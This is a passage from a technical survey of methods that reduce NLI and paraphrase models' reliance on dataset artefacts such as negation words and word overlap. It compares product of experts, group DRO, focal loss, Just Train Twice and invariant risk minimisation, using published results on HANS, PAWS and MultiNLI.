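When the artefact is known, these methods lower MultiNLI scores by at most about one point, although a reader could infer three or four points from the last column for reweighting and product of experts. Most raise HANS scores by five to eight points. The differences among the better methods are too small to rank them, because HANS scores vary a lot between training runs. For example, Utama and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.6 points for product of experts. Reweighting, the simplest loss, does as well as any other.

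A model that stops using an artefact can be expected to lose some in-distribution accuracy, because the artefact still helps predict labels on the MultiNLI test set. Some further loss is avoidable and occurs because the main model learns less from examples the bias-only model can predict. Utama and colleagues found that most of the accuracy lost under product of experts came from those examples. Adding the bias-only model's predictions back after training restored accuracy on MultiNLI but also brought back the poor results on HANS.

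This drop in accuracy is larger if the bias-only model is too capable. He and colleagues used a bag-of-words model as the bias-only model, which uses the words in both sentences but not their order. With product of experts, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 82.1%. The accuracy of an older network that also ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 56.3%, presumably because the bias-only model had already learned most of what that network could learn.

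The results also depend on the main model's ability. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues applied the debiased focal loss to SNLI with a hypothesis-only model. BERT gained 2.5 points on the hard subset and lost one on the full test set. InferSent, an older network that encodes each sentence separately, gained four points on the hard subset but lost nearly eleven on the full set.

Confidence regularisation avoids most of the cost but also gains less when the artefact is strong. In Quora Question Pairs, word overlap alone is enough to classify almost 80% of the training examples. Utama and colleagues tested BERT on PAWS, where high overlap is no guide to the answer:

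| Training on Quora pairs | PAWS, true paraphrases | PAWS, non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product of experts | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Learned mixin | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Because so many examples are predictable, most of the flattened targets are close to an even split, and the model learns little from them. The other two methods are much more accurate on non-paraphrases, though still only at about chance level, and they also reject many true paraphrases.

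The HANS averages also hide large weaknesses. With the debiased focal loss, BERT's accuracy on non-entailments whose hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise rose from 7% to 24%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on true entailments with rearranged words fell from 96% to 85%, so part of the gain comes from answering "entailment" less often. The bias-only models' features also included patterns that HANS tests, such as unbroken runs of words from the premise, so a practitioner who knows only roughly what is wrong with a dataset should expect smaller gains.

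### Several artefacts at once

Discounting one artefact does not protect a model against others, and it can lower accuracy on other tests. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* tested reweighting and product of experts on BERT with three bias-only models, based on word overlap, the hypothesis alone and sentence length. Reweighting for overlap raised accuracy on HANS from 63.8% to 69.2%. But it lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 70.6% on a test aimed at clues in the hypothesis, and lowered average accuracy on four general datasets from 58.0% to 56.8%. Reweighting for sentence length lowered accuracy on HANS to 56.9%.

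The obvious way to handle several artefacts is to combine the bias-only models. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did this with two, multiplying both of their predictions into the product of experts or averaging them for the debiased focal loss:

| Product of experts with | Hard subset of MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| No bias-only model (ordinary training) | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis-only model | 79.2 | 60.4 |
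| Word-overlap model | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Both | 78.6 | 68.0 |

The combination keeps most of the gain on the hard subset and does at least as well on HANS as the overlap model alone. Combining three bias-only models worked less well in the earlier comparison. Multiplying the three weights cut accuracy on HANS to 54.6%, and multiplying all the predictions gave 61.5%, both below ordinary training. The sentence-length model is a likely cause, since it lowered accuracy on HANS when used alone. Training three separate models and combining their predictions worked much better, with 72.5% on HANS and no loss on the general datasets, but it requires running three models instead of one.

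Results differ somewhat on how far a correction for one artefact carries over to others. He and colleagues found that product of experts with a hypothesis-only model greatly improved BERT's results on HANS, whereas the same combination slightly lowered them in the table above. He and colleagues trained BERT for eight epochs with this loss but four without it, so longer training may explain some of their gain.

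### Hiding the artefact from the classifier

An alternative is to remove the artefact from the model's internal representation of the text. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) applies this to InferSent, whose encoder turns each sentence into a vector. One classifier predicts the label from both vectors, and a second, the adversary, predicts it from the hypothesis vector alone. Training improves both classifiers but reverses the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder changes to make the adversary's task harder.

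Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, extended this to n adversaries. With ℓ for the cross-entropy loss, ŷ for the main prediction and ŷ_i for adversary i's prediction, the objective is

$$\min_{\text{encoder, classifier}}\;\max_{\text{adversaries}}\;\sum_{\text{examples}}\left[(1-\lambda)\,\ell(y,\hat{y}) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y,\hat{y}_i)\right]$$

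In the invented dataset, an adversary that learns the "not" rule has a loss of 0.50. The encoder can raise this to 0.69, the loss from guessing, by leaving "not" out of the hypothesis vector. But then "The museum is open today" and "The museum is not open today" have the same vector, so the main classifier cannot identify which one the premise contradicts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues argue more generally that the features a hypothesis-only model uses may also be necessary for the task.

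With one adversary, InferSent's accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.6% on SNLI, but from 68.0% to 66.3% on the hard subset, where the method should help most. Belinkov and colleagues also tried replacing some premises at random and reversing the gradient for those pairs, so that the model would not learn to predict the label without the right premise. This cut accuracy on the hard subset to 55.6%. One reason may be that a neutral pair often stays neutral with a different premise, so the method penalises some correct answers.

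A single adversary does not reliably remove the artefact, since a new classifier can still learn to detect it in the finished vectors. With vectors of 2,048 numbers, Stacey and colleagues found that such a classifier reached 66% accuracy after ordinary training, 62% after training with one adversary and 53% with 20. With vectors of 256 numbers, one adversary lowered accuracy to 44%, presumably because a smaller vector has less room to encode the artefact.

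Adversaries of this kind also require an artefact confined to one part of the input, so they do not apply directly to word overlap. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) pursue the same goal by instead training models to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label, which makes the premise harder to ignore.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

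Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, does without a bias-only model. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to their six MultiNLI groups, based on labels and negation words. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss of whichever group g is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

In practice, group DRO gives each group a weight that rises while the group's loss is high. The invented dataset has four groups, one for each cell of the original table. The "not" rule has a loss of 0.22 in the two groups of 400 and 1.61 in the two groups of 100. Ordinary training favours this rule, but guessing has a loss of only 0.69 in every group, so group DRO would favour a model that guesses. Only rules that work in all four groups can then lower the worst-group loss further.

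Group DRO stops working if the model memorises the training set, as BERT did with MultiNLI. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so minimising the largest changes little. The method therefore needs regularisation, which limits how closely the model fits the training data, for example by penalising large weights or stopping training early.

It also needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to name the artefact and mark where it occurs. This is easy when the artefact is a list of negation words and much harder when it is something like an unusual style. Each additional artefact multiplies the number of groups, leaving fewer examples in each.

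Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, add a term to group DRO that acts on the model's internal representation. They average the representations within each group. In the invented dataset, the difference between contradictions with "not" and contradictions without it would give a direction for the artefact. The difference between contradictions and entailments that both contain "not" would give a direction for the task. The extra term penalises the final classifier for relying on the artefact's direction and rewards it for relying on the task's. These are the BERT results in their comparison:

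| Method | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.9 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 63.7 |
| Resampling | 77.2 | 72.3 | 82.2 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 81.1 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 70.6 |
| Group DRO with the extra term | 80.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 74.0 |

Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by nine points without lowering average accuracy. On CivilComments, it raises worst-group accuracy less than simple resampling does and lowers average accuracy by more than three points. The extra term adds less than a point on MultiNLI, which is within the variation between runs, and more on CivilComments.

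The extra term helps most clearly on images of digits whose colour predicts the label. It raised worst-group accuracy from 38.7% to 56.0% when the colour matched the label 99% of the time, but only from 73.1% to 73.6% when the colour matched 80% of the time. The term may be most useful when counter-pattern examples are so rare that giving them more weight no longer helps much, though Park and colleagues did not test this on text.

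## Changing the loss when the artefact is not known

Most of the losses described so far require at least a rough description of the artefact, but the people who build a dataset rarely know all the patterns in it. SNLI, for example, came out in 2015, but the best-known papers on the clues in its hypotheses appeared in 2018. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) argues that analysing datasets for artefacts cannot keep up with the number of new datasets. The alternative is to use the training process to identify which examples follow an artefact.

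Most methods of this kind assume that a network learns a shortcut before it learns the task, or that a small network can learn the shortcut but not the task. If so, the examples that a small or briefly trained model gets right probably follow an artefact, and the ones it gets wrong are probably counter-pattern examples.

### Whether shortcuts come first

Utama and colleagues tested the assumption with an artificial artefact. They added a number representing a label to the hypothesis in 30% of MultiNLI training pairs. In one version of the data, the number matched the correct label in 90% of those pairs. Early in training, BERT classified almost every test pair correctly when the number matched the label and almost none when it didn't. The effect was similar but weaker when the number matched in only 60% of the pairs that had one. However, such a number is an unusually easy clue to learn,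 so the test favours the assumption.

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) studied natural artefacts by fine-tuning TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, on MultiNLI. They then sorted 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high confidence. TinyBERT had predicted contradiction for 46% of the pairs, nearly all with a negation word in the hypothesis, and entailment for 51%, most with high word overlap. It had therefore picked up two well-known artefacts without guidance. This is weaker evidence that it would find unknown ones, because the researchers mainly counted patterns they already knew. They did notice that words like "dull" and "boring" often led it to predict contradiction.

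LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give a mathematical proof for a simple case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They analyse a two-layer network whose inputs are lists of values, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither value predicts it alone. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a share c of the examples.

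Early in training, the network's weights on the shortcut and on the task signal both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the shortcut gives the right answer for most examples, their loss is small and they contribute little to the gradient, so the weight on the task signal almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if examples where the shortcut fails are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where it works and 0% on the rest. This happens even when there is enough training data to learn the task if the shortcut were absent.

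When c stays constant, the proof covers only the first phase. In simulations with larger values of c, some neurons pick up the task signal later in training, while others keep the shortcut. An idealised calculation for one neuron gives an idea of the timing. The shortcut settles where the network gives the label it points to a probability of 1 − c, which for the invented dataset is the familiar 0.8. The task signal then grows at the rate

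$$R(c) = 2c(1-c)\,\ln\frac{1-c}{c}$$

This is 0.44 for the invented dataset, where c is 0.2, and 0.09 if only 1% of the examples go against the pattern. The network relies on the shortcut alone for longer when such examples are rarer. The analysis doesn't cover pretrained models, and its shortcut was designed to be simpler than the task.

The order can also reverse. In another simplified model, Fazla and Hashemi find that the network learns the shortcut faster only if

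$$\beta_s(2m-1) > \beta_c$$

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the task signal, and m is the share of examples that follow the pattern. With m = 0.8, the shortcut's signal must be at least 1.7 times as strong as the task's.

Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, provide evidence of such a reversal in images of digits whose colour predicts the label. They compared ordinary training with their own method, which gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased classifier gets wrong, and with Learning from Failure, an earlier method by Nam and colleagues (2020) based on the same idea. These are the accuracies on test images without the correlation:

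| Counter-pattern images in training | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Vandenhirtz's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.9 | 70.2 | 85.2 |
| 10% | 91.2 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| 5% | 85.5 | 81.2 | 86.1 |
| 1% | 59.4 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| 0.5% | 43.7 | 60.4 | 71.6 |

When 20% of the examples were counter-pattern, as in the invented dataset, both corrections made performance worse. The researchers suggest that colour was probably not easier to learn than shape in those training sets. On a second image dataset, ordinary training and their method performed about equally at 20%. Someone who doesn't know the artefact also won't know how common the counter-pattern examples are, so they can't easily tell in advance whether a correction will help.

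### Plain focal loss

The simplest method has no second model. Plain focal loss, which computer-vision researchers designed for object detection, weights each example by the main model's own error:

$$L_{\text{plain focal}} = -(1-p_m)^{\gamma}\,\ln p_m$$

The debiased focal loss has the same form but takes its weight, (1 − p_b)^γ, from a bias-only model. The difference matters because p_m changes during training. Suppose γ is 2 and the main model starts by following the "not" rule with a probability of 0.8. Plain focal loss then gives pairs that follow the pattern a weight of 0.04 and counter-pattern pairs a weight of 0.64, as the debiased loss does. But if the main model memorises a counter-pattern pair and gives its label a probability of 0.95, the pair's weight drops to 0.0025, whereas the debiased loss would keep it at 0.64. Plain focal loss also reduces the weight of pairs that the model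 gets right by comparing the two sentences.

Focal loss doesn't remove the incentive to use the artefact. With γ = 2, a model that sees only the word "not" gets the lowest loss by giving the label it points to a probability of about 0.63, instead of the 0.80 that is best in ordinary training. The model is less confident, but it still relies on the artefact. Its loss is about 25% lower than from guessing, compared with 28% in ordinary training.

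Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022), in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, tested six values of γ on BERT and InferSent, with five runs for each. The BERT results were as follows, where γ = 0 is ordinary training:

| γ | MultiNLI | Hard MultiNLI | HANS, after MultiNLI | SNLI | Hard SNLI | HANS, after SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 52.2 | 90.3 | 79.7 | 58.1 |
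| 0.5 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 52.8 | 90.4 | 79.8 | 57.2 |
| 1 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 53.6 | 90.1 | 79.4 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 54.9 | 89.9 | 79.0 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 82.7 | 74.4 | 59.5 | 89.1 | 77.5 | 63.3 |
| 10 | 81.8 | 73.5 | 56.2 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 58.7 |

At γ = 5, accuracy on HANS rises by five to seven points and in-distribution accuracy falls by about one. InferSent gains only two or three points on HANS. Accuracy on the hard subsets falls as γ increases, so the loss doesn't help with clues in the hypothesis. BERT's predictions also become less certain, as the calculation for the "not" rule would suggest.

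Focal loss lowered BERT's accuracy on HANS when Rajič and colleagues added 1,000 HANS training examples to MultiNLI. BERT scored 94.2% on HANS after ordinary training on this mixture, and 67.6% after training with focal loss at γ = 5. With only 100 added examples, the two methods scored about the same. This is the opposite of the expected result, because focal loss should be most useful when a few counter-pattern examples are available to learn from.

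Even the gain without added examples may have little to do with artefacts. The researchers had stopped each run when the validation loss was lowest. When they let training continue, BERT reached 64.8% on HANS with the ordinary loss and 65.2% with focal loss. Longer training therefore raised the HANS score more than any value of γ did. Rajič and colleagues recommend debiased focal loss or a method with a shallow model instead. They didn't rerun those methods, but published results such as the seven-point gain on HANS from debiased focal loss support the choice.

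### Shallow models and weak learners

A second model can provide fixed weights without anyone designing it around an artefact. Utama and colleagues call their version self-debiasing:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the main model for several epochs on a small random sample, such as 2,000 MultiNLI pairs. This is the shallow model.
2. Run it on the rest of the training set, and record the probability it gives to each correct label as p_b.
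3. Train the main model with one of the losses for known artefacts, such as reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularisation, using these values of p_b.

The shallow model should be confident as well as biased. With the artificial number clue, a model trained for one pass over 5,000 examples usually gave its top label a probability of only about 0.4, so the losses would have had little effect. A model trained for three passes over 2,000 examples was much more confident, and scored 98% when the number was right and 8% when it was wrong.

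A shallow model may learn several artefacts at once, so the main model ends up learning less from a large part of the data. To limit this, Utama and colleagues also tried weakening the correction as training goes on, which they call annealing. At step t of T, they replace the shallow model's probabilities with

$$\tilde{p}_b(k) = \frac{p_b(k)^{\alpha_t}}{\sum_j p_b(j)^{\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - (1-a)\frac{t}{T}$$

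With two labels, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.67 when α_t is 0.5. When α_t is 0, it becomes 0.5, and training is the same as ordinary training. The final value a has to stay fairly close to 1, or the main model may learn the artefact.

Here are BERT's results with a bias-only model designed for the artefact and with a shallow model. The last two columns give F1 scores for one class each:

| Loss and source of p_b | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric | Quora, paraphrases | PAWS, non-paraphrases |
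|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 87.9 | 17.6 |
| Reweighting, designed | 83.5 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 66.5 | 85.5 | 51.2 |
| Reweighting, shallow | 81.4 | 68.6 | 87.2 | 65.6 | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| Reweighting, shallow, annealed | 82.3 | 69.7 | 87.1 | 65.5 | 79.4 | 61.8 |
| Confidence regularisation, designed | 84.5 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 66.2 | 85.0 | 30.9 |
| Confidence regularisation, shallow | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 | 83.9 | 33.1 |

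On HANS and FEVER Symmetric, the shallow model gives most of the gain of a designed one, a strong result for a method that uses no description of the artefact. The main drawback is on the Quora pairs, where reweighting lowers F1 for paraphrases by 12 points. Annealing recovers about a third of those points but reduces the gain on PAWS.

Sanh and colleagues limit the second model's size instead of its data. They fine-tune TinyBERT on the whole training set, freeze it and use it as the bias-only model in a product of experts. In some runs, they also add the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3. Their results on NLI, averaged over six runs, were:

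| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | Hard MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 46.7 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
| BERT, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |

TinyBERT treats almost every HANS pair as an entailment, so it has learned the overlap shortcut. Product of experts roughly doubles BERT's accuracy on the non-entailments but lowers its accuracy on the entailments by 17 points. Accuracy on the hard subset barely changes, even though TinyBERT had also learned the link between negation and contradiction. In question answering, product of experts lowers F1 on SQuAD from 88.7 to 83.1 and raises it only from 54.0 to 54.9 on one set of passages with distractor sentences. Adding the ordinary loss raises these scores to 86.5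 and 56.8. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the weak learner for question answering had picked up useful information as well as artefacts.

The weak learner must not be too good at the task. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a model of 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on HANS non-entailments but 3% on entailments and 28% on MultiNLI, which is worse than guessing. The larger weak learner classified most training pairs correctly with high confidence, so the main model learned mostly from the pairs that the weak learner got wrong, and came to reject entailments almost regardless of their content. Ordinary validation would reveal a failure this large, but the damage would be harder to notice if the weak learner had learned only part of the task.

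### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the first model's errors in an even simpler way:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on the full dataset, with each of these examples repeated k times.

If the first model has learned only the "not" rule, it gets the 200 counter-pattern pairs wrong, so its errors identify those pairs without anyone having to specify the rule. With k = 4 they count as 800, as many as the pairs that follow the pattern, and the accuracy of the "not" rule falls to 50%.

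Liu and colleagues compared the method with group DRO, which does need group labels for training:

| Method | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.4 | 67.9 | 92.6 | 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 80.8 | 70.2 | 92.5 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 69.9 |

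Just Train Twice achieves almost all of group DRO's gain on CivilComments, though the researchers note that balancing the labels works about as well there. On MultiNLI it achieves about half of group DRO's gain, and average accuracy falls by nearly four points.

The first model's errors on MultiNLI suggest why. The worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, makes up 1.0% of the training set. The first model gets two thirds of that group wrong, but the group still accounts for only 2.2% of the errors, which are the examples the method repeats. Many of the other errors are presumably just difficult examples, and some will be mislabelled. The clearest effect is on contradictions with a negation word, which are about a fifth as common among the errors as in the whole dataset. The method therefore shifts the balance against the artefact, but much less cleanly than in the invented dataset.

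The results depend heavily on when the first model stops training. If it trains for too long, it memorises the counter-pattern examples and makes few errors to collect, while stopping too soon leaves errors that are nearly random. On the bird pictures in Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well, and worst-group accuracy was lower with fewer or more epochs. LaBonte and Muthukumar explain that the first model should train at least until the shortcut dominates, because otherwise its errors may not correspond to the counter-pattern examples. Their analysis gives the order of magnitude of that time in their simple model, but no number of epochs for BERT.

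Liu and colleagues also tried collecting the errors again during the second round, using the model being trained. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they did this every 50 epochs and 77.1% when they did it every 10. The drop with more frequent collection may help explain the poor results of plain focal loss, which recalculates its weights at every step.

### Bias experts and contrastive losses

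Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, try to make the second model more biased. They found that a classifier with three labels learns artefacts more slowly, and the task sooner, than one that answers a yes/no question. One reason they give is that the three probabilities must add up to 1, so a low probability for one label raises the others even when the example contains no clue pointing to them.

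Their solution is to train one small classifier, or bias expert, for each label:

1. Fine-tune TinyBERT on the full task, and record its confidence q in each example's label.
2. For each label, train another TinyBERT to separate examples with that label from all the rest. Weight the examples with the label by q^α and the others by (1 − q)^α.
3. Combine the experts' outputs into one set of probabilities, and use it as p_b in a product of experts.

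The weights make the contradiction expert learn more from easy contradictions, most of which follow an artefact, and from entailments and neutral pairs that don't look typical of their label, such as an entailment with "not". The expert therefore has less chance to learn the clues to entailment.

With this method, BERT scored 72.6% on HANS, compared with 67.9% for Sanh and colleagues' method in the same table. It scored 68.1% against 65.7% on FEVER Symmetric and 58.1% against 46.4% on PAWS. In-distribution accuracy stayed within about one point of the earlier method's. The argument about competing labels cannot explain the gain on PAWS, because that task has only two labels and an ordinary classifier already answers a yes/no question. The improvement there must come from the weighting or some other difference. On HANS non-entailments, BERT still scored only 51.8%, about the same as guessing.

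Contrastive losses act on the model's internal representations, pulling together those of examples with the same label and pushing apart those of examples with different labels. *Focused Contrastive Loss for Classification With Pre-Trained Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) limits the comparison to examples near the boundary between labels. In principle this could help against artefacts. If "not" dominates the representation, a contradiction and an entailment that both contain it lie close together, and the loss would push the model to find another difference between them. But the researchers designed the loss to improve accuracy in general, and their evidence is better scores on text classification, named entity recognition and relation extraction, especially with few training examples. A model can improve on such benchmarks by using their artefacts more effectively, so these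 gains aren't evidence that it relies less on artefacts.

### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires training data from several environments, meaning sources or conditions in which the task is the same but the artefact varies in strength. Any correlation that changes between environments is suspect, so the artefact doesn't have to be identified in advance. IRM also doesn't assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task.

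The ideal is a representation for which one classifier is optimal in every environment at once. Finding it exactly is impractical, so the usual version adds a penalty to the loss. If Φ is the function that produces the model's logits and R^e is its average loss in environment e, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\left[R^{e}(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\left.\frac{\partial R^{e}(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

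The number w multiplies all the logits, so raising it makes the model more confident. If the model's confidence is right for an environment, a small change in w doesn't lower the loss there, and the penalty is zero.

Suppose two teams each wrote 500 pairs of the invented dataset, and the "not" rule is right for 90% of one team's pairs and 70% of the other's. A model that follows the rule with a probability of 0.8 is underconfident on the first team's pairs and overconfident on the second's. The gradients are −0.14 and 0.14, and their squares sum to 0.038. A model that ignores "not" and guesses has no penalty, but its loss, summed over the two environments, is 0.39 higher. Once λ exceeds about 10, ignoring "not" therefore gives a lower IRM objective than following the rule at that confidence. If the rule were right for 80% of each team's pairs, the penalty would be zero and IRM would keep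 the shortcut. Splitting a dataset at random therefore doesn't help, because the rule would be about equally accurate in both parts.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on three datasets: book reviews labelled as helpful or not, news articles by topic, and film plots by genre. They created shortcuts in each dataset in three ways, which gave nine configurations. They inserted words that depended on the label, inserted words that depended on a hidden factor that also influenced the label, or selected examples so that a feature and the label usually agreed. In two of the three methods, the shortcut agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in none of the out-of-distribution test examples. They trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

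IRM beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 points in all nine configurations when the shortcut was reversed. The largest gain was on film genres, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. When the shortcut still held, IRM lost 2.2 to 11.7 points. Even a small difference between the environments helped, and larger differences generally helped more.

Grunenwald and colleagues also tried two less artificial cases. In a set of biographies, they paired professions typical of men with professions typical of women, and resampled the data so that the person's gender was the one typical of the profession in 99% of biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. With the association reversed at test time, average accuracy over ten pairs rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy reached only 47.1%, presumably because their biographies are otherwise so similar.

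The other case was film reviews in which the name Morgan Freeman usually appeared with praise and Adam Sandler with criticism. After ordinary training, a misleading name cut accuracy by 18.6 points. IRM reduced this drop to 14.6 points with λ = 10 and 4.9 with λ = 100, although the last figure understates the names' effect because the effects in the two classes partly cancel out. The stronger penalty also made the model worse at judging reviews. Average out-of-distribution accuracy, which covers original reviews and both kinds of inserted name, was 73.9% with ordinary training, 74.5% with λ = 10 and 70.4% with λ = 100.

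These are good results for the penalty itself. But IRM, like group DRO, can fail when a fully fine-tuned model memorises the training set, because the penalty is then close to zero whatever rule the model has learned. Freezing DistilBERT avoids this, but people don't usually train such models that way.

The other problem is finding suitable environments. Grunenwald and colleagues built theirs so that the known shortcut varied. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) used the genres of MultiNLI as environments and found little benefit, but IRM did better when they constructed environments that differed in the strength of a known artefact. The genres probably helped little because the crowd workers followed the same instructions in all of them, so "not" predicts contradiction about equally well in each. Although IRM doesn't need a description of the artefact, choosing environments in which the artefact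 varies may well require one.

### Artefact labels in the validation set

A common objection to all these methods is that they use knowledge of the artefact after all. Each has settings to choose, such as γ, the size of the weak learner, k or λ, and researchers often choose them with a validation set that has artefact labels. For Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters on Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. These are the worst-group accuracies:

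| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average accuracy | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Ordinary training, also tuned for the worst group, reaches 72.6% and 47.2%, so Just Train Twice tuned without artefact labels does worse than ordinary training tuned with them. The other methods are also hard to tune without these labels. Selecting by in-distribution accuracy would mean choosing a γ of 0 or 0.5 for plain focal loss, and ordinary training over IRM in all nine of Grunenwald's configurations. Rajič and colleagues validated on MultiNLI genres absent from the training set, hoping this would help, but it still led them to stop training before accuracy on HANS had peaked.

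Labelling a validation set takes much less work than labelling a training set. Liu and colleagues needed only 119 labelled pictures for Waterbirds and 993 for CelebA to match their results with the full validation sets. With about 60 pictures for Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%. Using a small validation set reduces the labelling work, but somebody still has to know which groups to label.

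The objection is weaker against methods that work with the same settings on different artefacts. Utama and colleagues used HANS, FEVER Symmetric and PAWS only for evaluation, and the same procedure helped on all three. Sanh and colleagues kept the weak learner and the weight of the ordinary loss the same across inference, question answering and fact verification. Bias experts use a different α for each dataset (0.2, 0.01 and 0.3), which leaves more room for tuning to the artefact. A fixed procedure is therefore safer for a dataset with unknown artefacts, even if a tuned one has better published results.

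Knowing the artefact doesn't make tuning reliable either. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several corrections for image classifiers when training and validation data were both scarce and strongly biased. They could not choose settings or models reliably because the validation set had so few counter-pattern examples. They also tried to find the groups automatically, but the tool worked poorly when features were complex or groups were very unequal. Text datasets can also have too few of these examples. Entailments with a negation word make up about 0.7% of Sagawa and colleagues' MultiNLI training set, so a random validation set of 1,000 pairs would contain about seven, and one answer would change the measured accuracy for that group by about 14 points.

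## The case against balancing: limits of the data and the role of pretraining

Adding, selecting and reweighting examples are all ways to balance a dataset so that a word such as "not" no longer predicts the label. Some researchers doubt that anyone can balance a language dataset thoroughly enough, and some argue that a perfectly balanced one would teach a model the wrong things. Other research suggests that pretraining already provides some of the benefits people expect from balancing.

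### Treating every predictive word as an artefact

The argument starts from a very strict standard. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, hold that in a language understanding task no single word should give any information about the label. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negative review, for example after a negation or in sarcasm, and doesn't judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if, for two labels and every feature x_i,

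$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

In the tasks Gardner and colleagues define, no single feature predicts the label, so all the information about the label comes from how features combine. This makes even the link between "amazing" and praise spurious. Gardner and colleagues accept that this link helps a system sort real film reviews, but they don't count using it as understanding language.

The definition is an assumption about language, but the paper uses it to derive a result about data collection. Suppose a writer thinks of examples from an unbiased source but discards a share r of those that pair a certain word with the less obvious label. For every example kept with the obvious label, the writer keeps 1 − r with the other, so the obvious label's share is 1/(2 − r). The invented dataset, where 80% of the pairs with "not" are contradictions, corresponds to a writer who discards three quarters of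 the entailments containing "not". Collecting more examples from the same writer leaves the share at 80%.

Gardner and colleagues detect such words with the z statistic, which later researchers adopted for filtering and up-sampling. It measures how far a label's share departs from an even split. For "not" in the invented dataset, z is about 13.4. For SNLI, they set a threshold of about 5, which is strict enough to allow for testing 28,000 words at once. With two labels, a word that occurs 500 times crosses that threshold if 61% of its examples have the same label. A word that occurs 50,000 times crosses it at just over 51%. Larger datasets therefore contain more detectable artefacts, even if the writers' habits stay the same. In SNLI, the words with the highest scores for "neutral" are "for" and "to".

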